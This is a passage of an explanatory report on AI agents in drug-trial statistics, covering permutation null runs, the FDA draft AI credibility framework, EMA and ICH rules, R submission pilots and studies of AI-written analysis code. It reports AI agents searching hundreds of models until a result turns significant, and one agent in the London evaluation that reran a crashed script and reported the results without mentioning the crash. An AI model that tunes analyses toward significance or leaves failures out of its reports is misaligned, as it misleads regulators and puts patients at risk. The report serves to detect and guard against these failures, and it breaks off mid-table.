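Data from a randomised trial allow a more realistic test than data from invented patients. The analyst keeps every patient's real covariates and outcome, and shuffles the labels that show who received the drug. Shuffling breaks any link between treatment and outcome but preserves features such as odd distributions and correlated covariates. The shuffle should follow the trial's randomisation scheme. For instance, if the trial randomised patients separately within each country, the labels should be shuffled only within countries.

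In each null run, the analyst gives one shuffled dataset to the AI pipeline, which must repeat the whole search, including the discarded models and the decision to stop. Any significant result is a false positive.

Suppose 1,000 null runs give 120 results with p-values below 0.05. The estimated false positive rate is 12%, with a standard error of

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000) ≈ 0.010,

or about one percentage point. The true rate is therefore probably between 10% and 14%. A sound procedure would have given about 50 significant results, with a standard error of seven, so chance cannot plausibly explain 120.

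The sponsor could redesign the pipeline, or keep it and correct the p-value. If the pipeline reported a p-value of 0.01 for the real trial, and 30 of the 1,000 shuffled datasets gave a p-value of 0.01 or less, the corrected p-value would be 31/1,001, or about 0.031, because the real dataset is counted along with the shuffled ones. This is a permutation test, and the FDA's 2023 guidance allows sponsors to use such tests with covariate adjustment.

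The main limit on the test is computing time. At an hour per run, 1,000 runs take 1,000 hours, though many can run at once. With 100 runs, the standard error around a true rate of 5% is 2.2 percentage points, too large to tell 5% from 8% with confidence. But 50 runs would be enough to identify a pipeline with a rate of 40%. Researchers have already tried AI agents on shuffled data, so the test is practical at a modest scale.

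### Where a null run misleads

Shuffling tests whether the pipeline finds effects in a dataset where treatment made no difference to anyone. It also makes the two groups alike in every other respect, which hides some real problems. In the tirzepatide trial, for example, far more final weights were missing on placebo than on the highest dose. Shuffling would spread the missing weights evenly between the groups, so a pipeline that handled them badly could still pass. Null runs would also miss the error the EMA warned about, which arises when the groups differ both in size and in how much their outcomes vary.

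The gap is much wider with observational data, where shuffling also breaks the link between pollution and smoking or income. An analysis that doesn't adjust for smoking or income can have a false positive rate of 5% on the shuffled data, but on the real data it might attribute deaths caused by smoking to pollution almost every time. Passing the test would only show that the pipeline controls false positives that arise by chance.

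A better null run for such data keeps each person's real exposure, smoking and income but replaces the deaths with simulated ones that depend on everything except pollution. Dominici and her colleagues did something close to this for Pittsburgh, though they built in a small known effect. The simulation can include only influences that someone measured and modelled, so it cannot rule out a difference that nobody recorded.

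Null runs also mislead if the real result has already influenced the pipeline. A sponsor with a useless drug might try 20 sets of instructions for its AI system on the unblinded data and keep the one that gives a significant effect. That set may have a false positive rate of 5% when tested alone, but the full procedure of trying all 20 has a higher rate. Each null run would therefore have to include all 20 attempts, which requires a search log. An AI system that has stored notes from the real analysis, or learned the trial's published result during training, may also behave differently on the real data than on a shuffled copy.

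In a blinded trial, the sponsor can avoid much of this by doing the null runs before unblinding. These runs use patients' covariates and outcomes with made-up treatment labels assigned by a computer, so they don't need the real labels. The sponsor can compare versions of the pipeline, discard those with too many false positives, and lock the one it will use without knowing whether the drug worked.

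## The FDA's draft framework for judging AI models

A sponsor that locks its AI pipeline before unblinding and measures the pipeline's false positive rate with null runs may still not know whether the FDA would accept the result. The agency's fullest advice on AI in drug submissions is a 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The draft draws partly on the drug centre's experience with more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

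The draft covers AI models that produce information or data to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA wants evidence that such a model is credible, meaning that people can trust its performance in a particular context of use. The draft sets out seven nonbinding steps for gathering that evidence. The steps suit a model that measures or predicts something, but they are less suited to an AI agent that chooses an analysis, as a hypothetical submission shows.

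### A painkiller trial with 120 missing scores

Suppose a company runs a pivotal trial of a new painkiller, a trial it will rely on to show that the drug works. It randomises 600 patients evenly between drug and placebo and uses a 100-point scale to measure how far their pain has fallen after 12 weeks. Final scores are missing for 75 patients on the drug and 45 on placebo. In its statistical analysis plan, the company says only that it will fill the gaps by multiple imputation. An AI agent writes 500 candidate missing-data models, compares them and proposes one, which the company uses in its main analysis.

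Patients with final scores improved by an average of 12 points on the drug and 8 on placebo. The overall result depends on the model's assumptions about the patients without final scores. For simplicity, the table uses a standard error of 1.8 points throughout.

| Assumption about patients with no final score | Drug | Placebo | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They improved as much as measured patients in their own group | 12.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0.03 |
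| They improved as much as measured placebo patients | 11.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| They did not improve | 9.0 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 0.22 |

A statistician could defend any of these assumptions. The first makes sense if patients left because they moved house, the second if the drug's benefit ends when patients stop taking it, and the third if patients left because they were still in pain.

All 500 candidates use the same 480 measured scores, so their results would be closely correlated. If the drug were useless, the agent could see who took it, and every pair of test statistics had a correlation of 0.9, the lowest of the 500 p-values would be significant about 30% of the time. With a correlation of 0.99, it would still be significant about 10% of the time, twice the nominal rate.

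### Steps 1 to 3: how much depends on the model

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants an AI model to predict each person's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so that low-risk participants can go home.

Step 1 is to define the question of interest, in this case which participants are at low enough risk to go without inpatient monitoring. Step 2 is to define the context of use. The model's role is to sort participants into low-risk and high-risk groups, and its scope is wide because its output alone will determine who goes home.

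Step 3 assesses model risk, which combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's evidence counts relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision could be. In the monitoring example both are high, so model risk is high. The FDA contrasts this with an AI system that checks fill levels in photographs of drug vials. A wrong volume could also cause serious harm, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch, so model influence is low and model risk is medium.

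Model risk therefore depends on how the sponsor uses a model as well as on how bad a mistake would be. In the painkiller trial, the sponsor has some freedom to make that risk look small through its wording of the question of interest. It could ask "Does the drug reduce pain?" or "What would the missing scores have been?" The FDA judges decision consequence from the question, without considering the context of use. A reviewer should insist on the broader question, because a wrong answer to it could put a useless painkiller on the market, while a wrong answer to the narrower one sounds like a technical problem.

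Step 2 would at least show that the model's output goes straight into the main analysis and whether the sponsor plans other analyses to back it up.

The table shows that the choice of model can decide whether the trial succeeds, so model influence is high, even though the sponsor might argue that it is low because 80% of the scores are real measurements. In Lilly's tirzepatide trial, by contrast, large changes to the filled-in values left the conclusion unchanged. A missing-data model can therefore pose a high risk in one trial and a low risk in another. The FDA gives no numerical scale for influence and leaves the rating to experts on both sides, who could base their judgement on sensitivity analyses like Lilly's.

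### Is the AI model the fitted model or the agent?

The sponsor also has to decide whether "the AI model" means the fitted missing-data model, which produced the 120 scores, or the agent that selected it.

The FDA defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. An agent that recommends a statistical model meets this definition. But the fitted model might be an ordinary regression that nobody would call AI, so the sponsor could claim that its submission contains no AI model and that the agent was just an office tool.

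The draft excludes some office uses, such as allocating resources or writing the submission, but only if they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. Choosing the missing-data model affects the reliability of the result, so the agent belongs within the draft's scope. But the FDA never discusses such a case, and a sponsor could in good faith conclude that the agent is excluded. The agency encourages sponsors who are unsure to ask early.

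This gap may exist because the FDA adapted the framework's first three steps from an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for physics-based models of medical devices. An engineer who models the stress on an implant takes the main equations from physics, so a reviewer mostly needs to check that the software solves them correctly and that the predictions match experiments. The reviewer rarely needs to know how many other equations the engineer tried.

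The information the FDA requests in step 4 changes completely with the answer:

| What the FDA asks about | The fitted missing-data model | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Patients' characteristics and earlier pain scores; 120 final scores | The dataset, instructions and tools; a proposed model |
| Training data | Records of the 480 measured patients | Whatever its developer trained it on |
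| Test data | Final scores kept out of the fitting | Other trials, including shuffled ones |
| Performance | Error in the predicted scores | How often it finds an effect when there is none |

A reviewer needs both columns because the fitted model could predict well even if the agent had tried different analyses until the drug looked effective, and an agent with a good record could still choose badly in this analysis.

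If a sponsor uses a pre-trained model, the FDA wants to know which dataset the developer trained it on. This would be hard to provide for a commercial agent, because AI companies seldom disclose their training data in full. A sponsor could reasonably object that it cannot supply this information and that the information would not help much. A reviewer would learn more about the agent's false positive rate from a few hundred null runs than from a list of its training data.

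### Step 4: what the sponsor has to describe

In step 4, the sponsor writes a credibility assessment plan, which describes the model, how it was developed and how the sponsor will test it. For a high-risk model, the FDA may request everything the draft framework lists, and more.

The list includes the model's inputs, structure and parameters, the process for selecting its features (the patient characteristics it uses), and the reason for choosing this type of model. It also includes any loss function, the measure of error that the model is fitted to minimise. A candid sponsor would explain that an agent compared 500 models and name the score it used to rank them. A reviewer could then tell whether the agent was trying to predict pain scores accurately or to make the p-value small.

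A less candid sponsor could write that it chose the model because it handles skewed pain scores and makes good use of earlier visits. This might be true, but it would also be true of many of the rejected models. The FDA does not ask in any of the seven steps how many candidates the sponsor tried, what results the rejected ones gave, or how often the whole procedure finds an effect when there is none.

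The draft seems to assume that developers compare only a small number of models. It divides the development data into training data, which fit the models, and tuning data, which developers typically use "to evaluate a small number of trained AI models". (Many machine-learning researchers call tuning data "validation data", a usage the FDA avoids.) The quoted phrase describes typical practice and doesn't set a limit, so comparing 500 models would not break any rule.

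The number of candidates matters because the best score is partly luck. Suppose all the candidates are equally good, so their scores on the tuning data differ only by chance. If those chance errors are independent, the best of five will look about 1.2 standard deviations better than it is, and the best of 500 about 3.0. Similar candidates have similar errors, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

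Two of the FDA's other requests do not fully address the effect of choosing among many models. The sponsor should describe how it prevented overfitting, for instance by regularisation, which penalises complicated models. Regularisation makes each candidate less likely to fit chance patterns but does not correct for picking the best of 500. The sponsor should also give confidence intervals for the model's performance, but the usual formulas do not account for the search.

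The evaluation part of step 4 offers the best protection. Test data should be independent of the development data and should not be used in training. They might come from another trial or another health system. If the sponsor used any of the same data for development and testing, it has to explain and justify the overlap. A model chosen because of lucky results on the tuning data will usually do worse on fresh data, so a reviewer could see how much of its apparent advantage was real.

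However, the FDA doesn't tell sponsors to use the test data only once. An agent could test a model, read the score, revise the model and test it again, without training on the test data. The Duke group did much the same with its Lung Metagene Score. The question about overlapping data might reveal this, but only if the sponsor counts repeated testing as part of development.

### When no test data can settle the choice

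Even a single test on fresh data may not show how well a missing-data model works. An agent would naturally compare such models by hiding some final pain scores that it knows, having each model predict them, and favoring the most accurate. This measures how well a model predicts pain in patients who stayed in the trial, but the sponsor needs predictions for patients who left.

All three assumptions in the first table fit the same 480 measured scores. They differ only in what they imply about the 120 patients whose scores are missing, so accuracy on the known scores can't be used to choose between them. An agent could search through 500 or 500,000 models and keep improving its accuracy on those scores without getting any closer to knowing which assumption is right.

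The sponsor needs evidence from people who resemble the missing patients. It could use data from patients who stopped treatment but still gave a final score, as Lilly did, or from an earlier trial that tracked down its dropouts.

The part of the draft on testing the model would be the most useful to a reviewer. The FDA wants the sponsor to explain how the test data apply to the context of use, because a model may perform worse on people who differ from those in its development data. It also asks for the limitations of the approach. To answer properly, a sponsor that had tested its model only on patients who stayed in the trial would have to disclose that.

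Two further requests suit agents surprisingly well. The FDA says that repeatability studies may help to measure uncertainty. A sponsor could run the agent 20 times on the same dataset, and if the runs produced all three p-values in the table, the submitted result would be little better than one picked at random. The FDA also asks that, if people take part in the model's decisions, the evaluation cover the performance of people and AI together. In the painkiller trial, that would include the statistician who read the agent's proposals and asked for changes.

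### Steps 5 to 7: timing and second attempts

In step 5, the sponsor carries out the plan. In step 6, it reports the results and any deviations from the plan. In step 7, the sponsor or the FDA decides whether the model is good enough for its context of use.

How much this reveals depends on when the sponsor wrote the plan. If the plan came before the search and limited the agent to 500 candidates, the sponsor would have to report a search of 900 as a deviation. If the sponsor wrote the plan after the search, it could describe only the winning model and would have no deviation to report.

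The FDA does not require the plan to come before the search or the unblinding. It strongly encourages sponsors to discuss their plans early, but whether and when they submit the plan depends on the case. A sponsor may keep the final report in its files until the FDA asks for it, for example during an inspection.

Older rules fill part of this gap, because a pivotal trial still needs a statistical analysis plan written before unblinding. A reviewer could therefore object to the painkiller analysis without using the AI framework, but only after finding out that the agent had seen the treatment groups.

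If a model fails in step 7, the sponsor can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, test the model more rigorously, add development data, introduce controls, or change the modelling approach. It can also give up the proposed use or revise it "in an iterative fashion".

For the painkiller, reducing the AI model's influence would work best. If the analysis plan had named a standard missing-data model, the sponsor could have used it for the main result and presented the agent's choice as a sensitivity analysis. Since the plan didn't name one, the FDA could ask for the result under a range of assumptions and put little weight on the favourable one.

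Changing the modelling approach would be riskier. An engineer whose camera misreads vials should improve the camera and test it again on new vials, but a sponsor that already knows its trial results has no new patients to test on. A revised missing-data model would therefore be a 501st candidate analysis of the same data.

### A biopsy tool that fits the framework

AIM-NASH, an AI model that regulators have approved for use in pivotal trials, shows what the framework does well. The model, from the American company PathAI, helps pathologists grade biopsies in MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and the liver becomes inflamed and scarred. Trials of MASH drugs depend heavily on these grades, and pathologists often disagree about them.

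The tool examines a digital image of the biopsy and proposes scores for fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring. A pathologist then accepts or rejects the scores. PathAI trained the tool on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who had assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials.

The EMA qualified AIM-NASH in March 2025, and the FDA followed in December. Any company can use a qualified tool for its stated purpose without proving its value from scratch. The evidence for the EMA's decision showed that one pathologist using AIM-NASH gave less variable readings than the usual consensus of three pathologists working without it. The decision applies to a locked model, and a major change would require a new qualification.

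Each step of the FDA's framework has a clear answer here. The question is how severe the disease is in a given biopsy, the context of use is grading with a pathologist in charge, and the model can be tested against expert readings. Because PathAI locked the model first, the number of versions it tried during development does not affect the false positive rate of a later trial, as with Unlearn's prognostic scores.

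Grading errors also tend to do a different kind of damage from a biased choice of analysis. Suppose 40% of patients on a drug recover and 20% on placebo do, and a tool correctly identifies 90% of recoveries and 90% of non-recoveries. It will report recovery rates of

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 42% on the drug, and

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26% on placebo.

The measured benefit shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16. If the drug did nothing, the errors would not create an apparent effect, because both groups would have the same measured rate on average. This holds only if the tool makes mistakes equally often in both groups. A drug that changed the look of the tissue without curing the disease could cause more errors in treated patients, which is a good reason to keep a pathologist involved and to test the tool on biopsies from treated patients.

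AIM-NASH supplies one measurement and does not change the analysis plan. The sponsor still decides in advance how to compare the groups and handle missing biopsies. An agent that makes those decisions after seeing the results can produce a spurious effect even when the measurements are accurate.

### What the EMA and ICH ask for

The EMA addresses the painkiller case more closely than the FDA does. Its *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) treats AI models that transform, analyse or interpret trial data as part of the statistical analysis. In a pivotal trial, the sponsor should lock every model and data preparation step, and document them in the analysis plan, before anyone opens the dataset that will test the hypothesis. If the sponsor then makes an unplanned change to a model, the EMA considers the result post hoc and unsuitable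 as confirmatory evidence.

The painkiller analysis would fail this test if the agent had searched the unblinded data. It might even fail if the agent had searched the blinded data, depending on what counts as opening a dataset.

The reflection paper is also clearer about test data, which the developer may use only once, to test the finished model. If the result is poor and development continues, those data become part of development and the developer needs a new test set. An agent that returned to the same test data ten times would break this rule.

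The EMA expects to receive an AI model's full architecture, its training data, and logs from its development, validation and testing if the model has a large effect on a regulatory decision or on patients' safety and the agency has not already qualified it for that use. Those logs could serve as a search log if they included the rejected candidates, but the EMA does not explicitly ask for this, and a sponsor might keep only the logs for the selected model. The EMA set out these expectations in a reflection paper, which has less force than a formal guideline.

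In January 2026 the two agencies published ten joint principles of good AI practice in drug development. They are short and general, and cover matters such as a clear context of use, suitable expertise and management of the model throughout its life. Two are relevant to agents. One is to keep traceable records of data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions, which could reasonably include the decision to reject 499 models. Another is to assess the performance of the complete system, including how people interact with the AI, which supports treating the agent as part of what the sponsor must test. But the FDA describes the principles as something companies "can consider", so a reviewer could not easily insist on either reading.

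ICH's M15, *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development*, released as a draft in November 2024, covers the use of computer models to guide decisions such as which dose to test. Its terms are close to the FDA's and include question of interest, context of use, model influence and model risk. It adds model impact, which is how far the proposed use departs from what regulators normally expect. Replacing a standard missing-data method with one invented by an AI agent would therefore attract more scrutiny than using a familiar model.

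Under M15, the sponsor sets out its data, methods and criteria for judging the model in an analysis plan, then reports what it did. If the plan included the agent's instructions, the score it should improve and a rule for stopping, a reviewer could compare the agent's search with the plan. M15 lets the sponsor decide whether to include that much detail. It was written mainly for specialists who build a model from knowledge of a drug and a disease and revise it as they learn more. Such work normally involves some trial and error, which an agency could not sensibly ban.

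### The draft in December 2026

The FDA published its framework in the last weeks of the Biden administration and took comments until 7 April 2025. President Trump's early executive orders on AI did not appear to affect it, according to C&M Health Law's *FDA proposes framework to assess AI model output credibility* (2025). In June 2026 the agency's drug centre still described it as a draft on its website, and there is no sign that the agency has completed it since. On a web page dated 16 November, the FDA (2026) calls advancing a regulatory framework for AI "a key priority".

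That page no longer uses the term AI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in their documents, and the FDA (2026) adopted the new term on 16 November. Existing guidance stays in force as written until its next substantive revision, and sponsors have no new obligations. The legal definition hasn't changed either, because the order and the FDA's draft refer to the same statute.

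The FDA has meanwhile changed leaders repeatedly. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December. Bascom and Cooper report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (2026) that Sara Brenner is taking over as acting commissioner. In November, the White House had withdrawn Heidi Overton's nomination for the permanent post, according to Scripps News' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026). The agency's chief AI officer and acting chief information officer have also left.

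This turnover threatens informal policies more than formal ones. Makary announced many changes through press releases, journal articles and podcasts, and Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) warns that such policies are easier to reverse and harder to defend in court. The AI framework went through the formal process, with a public notice and a comment period, so it should be more durable. The turnover is more likely to delay the framework than to undo it.

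Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as the drug centre's contact for questions, now works for Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug makers. In July 2026 she told PharmaVoice that the FDA had not changed its policy on sponsors' use of AI and that she did not expect it to. The departures mainly created uncertainty about the agency's internal use of AI. She wants the FDA to streamline its policymaking on matters such as how companies validate AI tools for trials. She estimates that even the fastest guidance would take about a year, which "in the age of AI is very slow".

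A Senate health committee report also called for clearer FDA guidance on AI in product development and review, according to Manatt's *Senate HELP Committee Releases Report on Proposed FDA Reforms*. In October 2026 a senator released a draft bill that would give the FDA new powers to oversee AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

The drug centre's published plans concentrate on other uses of AI. In February, the FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) listed one document that named AI, which was about drug manufacturing. A July update added guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to Eglovitch's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (2026). The agenda covers only new and revised drafts, so it doesn't show when the FDA might finish the January 2025 framework. Until then, reviewers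 who want to know about the other 499 missing-data models will have to ask on their own initiative.

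## Re-running a drug submission when AI wrote the code

When people set the analysis plan and AI only writes the program that carries it out, the reviewer has to check whether the program follows the plan, rather than ask about rejected models. The natural first step is to run the program, but reviewers often get stuck there, even when people wrote the code.

Drug companies have traditionally programmed their analyses in SAS, a commercial package that FDA statisticians know well. Many now also use R, a free language with thousands of user-written add-on packages. The R Consortium, a non-profit that supports the language, runs a working group in which drug companies and FDA staff test whether reviewers can install R code and regenerate a trial's tables. Since 2021 the group has sent the FDA five pilot submissions that use simulated data. The R Consortium makes all the data, code and documents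 public.

### Five pilot submissions

Sponsors send trial data to the FDA in standard layouts. The Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM) organises the data investigators collected, such as each patient's memory score at each visit. The Analysis Data Model (ADaM) holds the values statisticians derive from them, such as the change in score since the first visit. Programs then turn the ADaM datasets into tables and figures. In *Open-Source Software for Regulatory Submissions and Regulatory Environments*, the FDA statistician Paul Schuette quotes the agency's request for the source code behind every ADaM dataset, table and figure in the primary and secondary efficacy analyses. Sponsors also send an Analysis Data Reviewer's Guide, which explains the datasets and names the software. In the pilots, the guide also gives step-by-step instructions for installing the software.

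The first pilot, in November 2021, had only four R programs, which produced three tables and a figure. FDA staff reproduced the numbers, according to the R Consortium's *Successful R-based Test Package Submitted to FDA* (2021). They replied within two weeks with two minor findings, which the R Consortium addressed in an updated package.

A year later the group sent the same results as an interactive app in which reviewers could select subgroups of patients. R Consortium's *Minutes 2023-03-03* (2023) describe a bug in which a subgroup selected for the survival curve was also applied to the rest of the app without warning, because one option was set wrongly. The app could also calculate p-values for subgroups that no analysis plan had mentioned, so a user could click through subgroups in search of a significant result. After reviewers raised this, the team removed p-values from the filtered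 tables, according to Appsilon's *R in FDA Submissions*.

The third pilot, in August 2023, added the programs that build ADaM datasets from SDTM data. FDA reviewers regenerated all four outputs, but one reviewer, Hye Soo Cho, noticed "quite different p-values" from those in the first pilot, which had analysed the same trial. The team had corrected discrepancies in the original ADaM datasets. Both versions were computationally reproducible. According to the R Consortium's record, Cho asked which result was right and could not tell because the team had not sent a statistical analysis plan. The team resubmitted in April 2024, and the FDA sent its final letter that August (Leng and Laxamana, 2024, *News from R Submissions Working Group*).

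The fourth pilot was meant to spare reviewers the installation work. One version of the app ran in a web browser using WebAssembly. Another came in a container, which bundles a program with nearly all the software it needs so that it should run the same way on any computer. Nantz (2025) reports in *Minutes 2025-12-05* that FDA staff tested both versions in about 15 computing environments. The browser version caused no major problems, though reviewers still had to restore R packages and start a web server.

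The container depends on a Windows component that a recent security policy bars from FDA reviewers' computers. In May 2026 the agency concluded that containers, as currently implemented, may not be robust enough for submissions, according to R Consortium's *Beyond Feasibility* (2026). This is a setback because containers are a standard way to make code reproducible elsewhere.

The fifth pilot, in autumn 2025, replaced the usual data file format with a newer one. The team had used R 4.4.3, which was too new for most reviewers' computers. Cho tried a workstation with R 4.5.0, but a package would not install because the guide had specified build tools for the 4.4 series. In May 2026 the team was still preparing an official resubmission (Nantz, 2026, *Minutes 2026-05-01*).

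Real submissions seem to fare worse than the pilots. In June 2026 Cho told the group that she could recreate the software environment and run the code for only about 10% of the R submissions she had reviewed (Nantz, 2026, *Minutes 2026-06-05*). This is one reviewer's estimate, and the minutes don't give the number of submissions. Some sponsors had cited the pilots to justify using R, although their own submissions were much larger and used more packages.

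By the time Cho spoke, FDA reviewers were already asking more and more sponsors for equivalent SAS code. R Consortium's *Making R Submissions Reviewable for FDA* (2026) lists common faults, including in-house packages that the sponsor forgot to send, file paths that exist only on the sponsor's network, and scripts that call other scripts with no clear starting point. It warns that AI makes it even easier to produce overcomplicated code with hidden settings. Schuette suggested that sponsors send a minimal version of the code that calculates the key results without the formatting. A sponsor could also test the submission on a clean Windows computer before sending it, which would catch many of these faults with little effort.

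The pilots have not yet tested how the FDA would respond to AI-written code. In a sixth pilot, volunteers are using AI coding assistants to write more programs for the original test data, but the R Consortium's *R Submission Pilot 6* describes this as exploratory work that the group will not formally submit.

### What the rules ask of software

FDA's *Statistical Software Clarifying Statement* (2015) lets sponsors choose their software. It asks them to document the packages they use, including the version and build, and repeats ICH E9's advice that software should be reliable and that records of its testing should be available.

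Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records that companies keep or submit under FDA rules. It requires companies to validate their systems for "accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance" and to keep time-stamped audit trails of what users enter and change. ICH's good clinical practice guideline, E6(R3), also calls for companies to validate computerised systems, in proportion to what a system does and how much harm a failure could cause. Under the guideline, companies should also validate later changes to a system.

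An audit trail can show who changed a patient's recorded weight and when. It probably would not show the instructions a programmer gave an AI model, or the programs the model wrote and discarded, unless the company treated those as records it had to keep. The FDA says in its statement that Title 21 does not explicitly discuss statistical software.

### Validating the AI or validating its program

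"Consistent intended performance" is a difficult standard for an AI model to meet, because it may write a different program each time it gets the same instructions. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the results vary. The researchers gave AI agents the data and a description of the methods from published economics and political science papers, but not the original code or results, and asked them to recalculate the results tables. For 20 of the papers, two agents each did the whole task three times. Between two runs of the same agent, the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error in 25–32% of comparisons. A difference that large can easily make a significant result non-significant.

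A human programmer might also write a different program tomorrow, so companies train their programmers and check the programs they write, rather than validating the programmers. The same approach works for AI because a saved program doesn't depend on the model that wrote it. A sponsor can compare the program with the plan line by line, run it on invented data with a known answer, and store it unchanged with the versions of R and the packages it uses. If the developer later withdraws the AI model, the program will still run and the results of those checks will still hold.

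Validating the AI model cannot replace these checks. Suppose a company shows that its model gets 99% of tables right, then uses it to program the 500 tables in a submission. On average, five tables will be wrong, and if the errors are independent, the chance that all 500 are right is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. The company could use the 99% figure to decide how much checking to do, but not to identify the wrong tables.

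The AI model that wrote the program needs validation if the finished program still uses it. For example, each time the program runs, it might send patients' descriptions of side effects to the model to be sorted into categories. The model is then part of the analysis, and the sponsor has to lock it as well as the code, or a reviewer who reruns the program may get a different table.

Checking a program against the plan works only if the plan is clear enough. Kohler and colleagues tested AI agents on 48 papers whose results other people had already reproduced with the original code. The agents' coefficients had the same sign as the published ones 75–91% of the time, depending on the agent. For the best agent, more than 80% of the coefficients it produced fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. A second AI system traced the discrepancies and attributed the largest share to papers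 that had left out or misdescribed something the original code did. For example, one paper did not explain how its data coded political parties, so one agent guessed that 100 meant Democrats and another guessed, correctly, that 200 did.

These attributions are rough, since human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 they checked and were unsure about another ten. The plan for a pivotal trial should also leave fewer gaps than a journal article. But when a plan says only "multiple imputation", as in the painkiller example, an AI programmer still has to guess.

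### When both programmers are the same model

Drug companies often check important results by independent double programming. Two people each write a program from the same specification, without seeing each other's code, and compare the output. If the numbers differ, at least one program is wrong or the specification is ambiguous.

The method relies on the two programmers making different mistakes. Suppose each gets 5% of tables wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25% of tables, and the comparison will miss an error on those tables only if both arrive at the same wrong number. If they always make the same mistakes, the comparison will miss all 5%.

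Two copies of one AI model may come closer to the second case. The best evidence so far is *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), an evaluation from University College London. The researchers used a public dataset on 7,802 eyes treated for a form of macular degeneration, which damages central vision, and compared the agent's work with a published analysis and its R code. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three versions that differed in how independently they worked. In nine runs it received only the study's aims, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In nine others it received a detailed plan. (Nine further runs only proposed research questions.)

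One run failed completely. The other 17 gave a median time for eyes to reach good vision of 2.03 or 2.04 years, so a reviewer who checked only that number would have found nothing wrong. But in seven of the nine runs without a supplied plan, the agent analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. The researchers traced this to a strict inequality in the code, which excluded eyes on the boundary for entering the analysis.

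Suppose a company had used two of those nine runs as its two programmers. There are 36 possible pairs. In 21 of them, both programs would have given the same wrong number of eyes. In 14, they would have given different numbers and exposed the problem, and in only one would both have given the right number.

A detailed plan fixed most of this, since seven of the eight completed runs that had one included the right number of eyes. But a new shared error appeared. The plan included an instruction, with reasons, to leave the number of injections out of the regression, but every run that used the plan's data structure put it in anyway. Four of the eight runs then reported a hazard ratio between 1.22 and 1.26 instead of 1.43. (The hazard ratio here measures how much faster eyes reached good vision if they could read five more letters on an eye chart at the start.) Three of the four ratios round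 to 1.26, so two of these programs could have agreed to two decimal places and both been wrong.

This was a small study of one model on one dataset, and it was not designed to test double programming. Newer models may make fewer such errors. Nobody has shown how often models from two different companies make the same mistake, though the agents that disagreed about the code for Democrats used models from different developers. Until there is better evidence, a sponsor that uses AI for one program would be wise to have a person write the other, at least for the main results. The sponsor could also run both programs on invented patients whose values fall exactly on each boundary in the plan.

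In one run of the London evaluation, the agent's script crashed. The agent corrected it, reran the analysis, and reported the new results in its summary without mentioning the crash. Anyone who later ran the original script would have got an error instead of the reported numbers. A sponsor can prevent this mismatch by running the saved programs from start to finish, with no AI involved, and submitting only the output of that run.

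### Leaving the arithmetic to ordinary programs

AI can also help check finished tables. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes PROVE, a system in which a language model works out what each row and column means, but only ordinary programs decide whether the numbers are right. If a table reports 14 of 86 patients as 16%, for example, a program recalculates the percentage. Other programs check whether related tables use compatible numbers of patients.

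Lu and colleagues, who work for two drug companies, created ten sets of tables for a simulated cancer trial and planted 15 errors in each. When the tables used exactly the labels PROVE expected, it found every error without a language model. When the researchers reworded some labels, simple label matching found 53% of the errors, and a more tolerant version found 59%. With a language model to interpret the labels, PROVE found 99%.

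Seven statisticians, who each checked one set for 15 minutes to an hour, found 47% of the planted errors, and about half of what they flagged was not a planted error. A real quality check would allow far more time. PROVE already had rules for every type of planted error, so it would probably find a smaller share of the errors in a real submission.

PROVE checks for numbers that contradict each other, but an error in the analysis may not cause a contradiction. If a program drops the same 184 eyes from every table, the tables will still agree. A check like this can therefore replace some of the tedious comparison of tables, but not a review of the code that selected the patients.

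### When the reviewer uses AI

In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff, and said it was already using it to speed up reviews of trial protocols. In March 2026, however, Schuette told the R working group that the FDA used AI for research and administration but not for "direct drug review", according to minutes from the R Consortium (2026). The two statements are compatible if "direct drug review" means judging the evidence for a drug. Schuette's exact words may also have been different, since an AI tool helped summarise the meeting and wrote the name of the R package renv as "REMV".

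An AI agent could be very useful to a reviewer who cannot get a sponsor's code to run. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 published papers, each with its data and code. Many of the programs had faults that FDA reviewers also run into, such as missing packages and file paths from someone else's computer. Claude Code got every program to run and gave the right answer in 93% of tasks, compared with 62% for Codex.

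Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and the correct answer was to say so. Both agents did this every time when they had only the data and code. The researchers then gave the agents the published paper as well. In a further test, they also told the agents to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the paper's. The table shows how often the agents correctly identified the impossible tasks.

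| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
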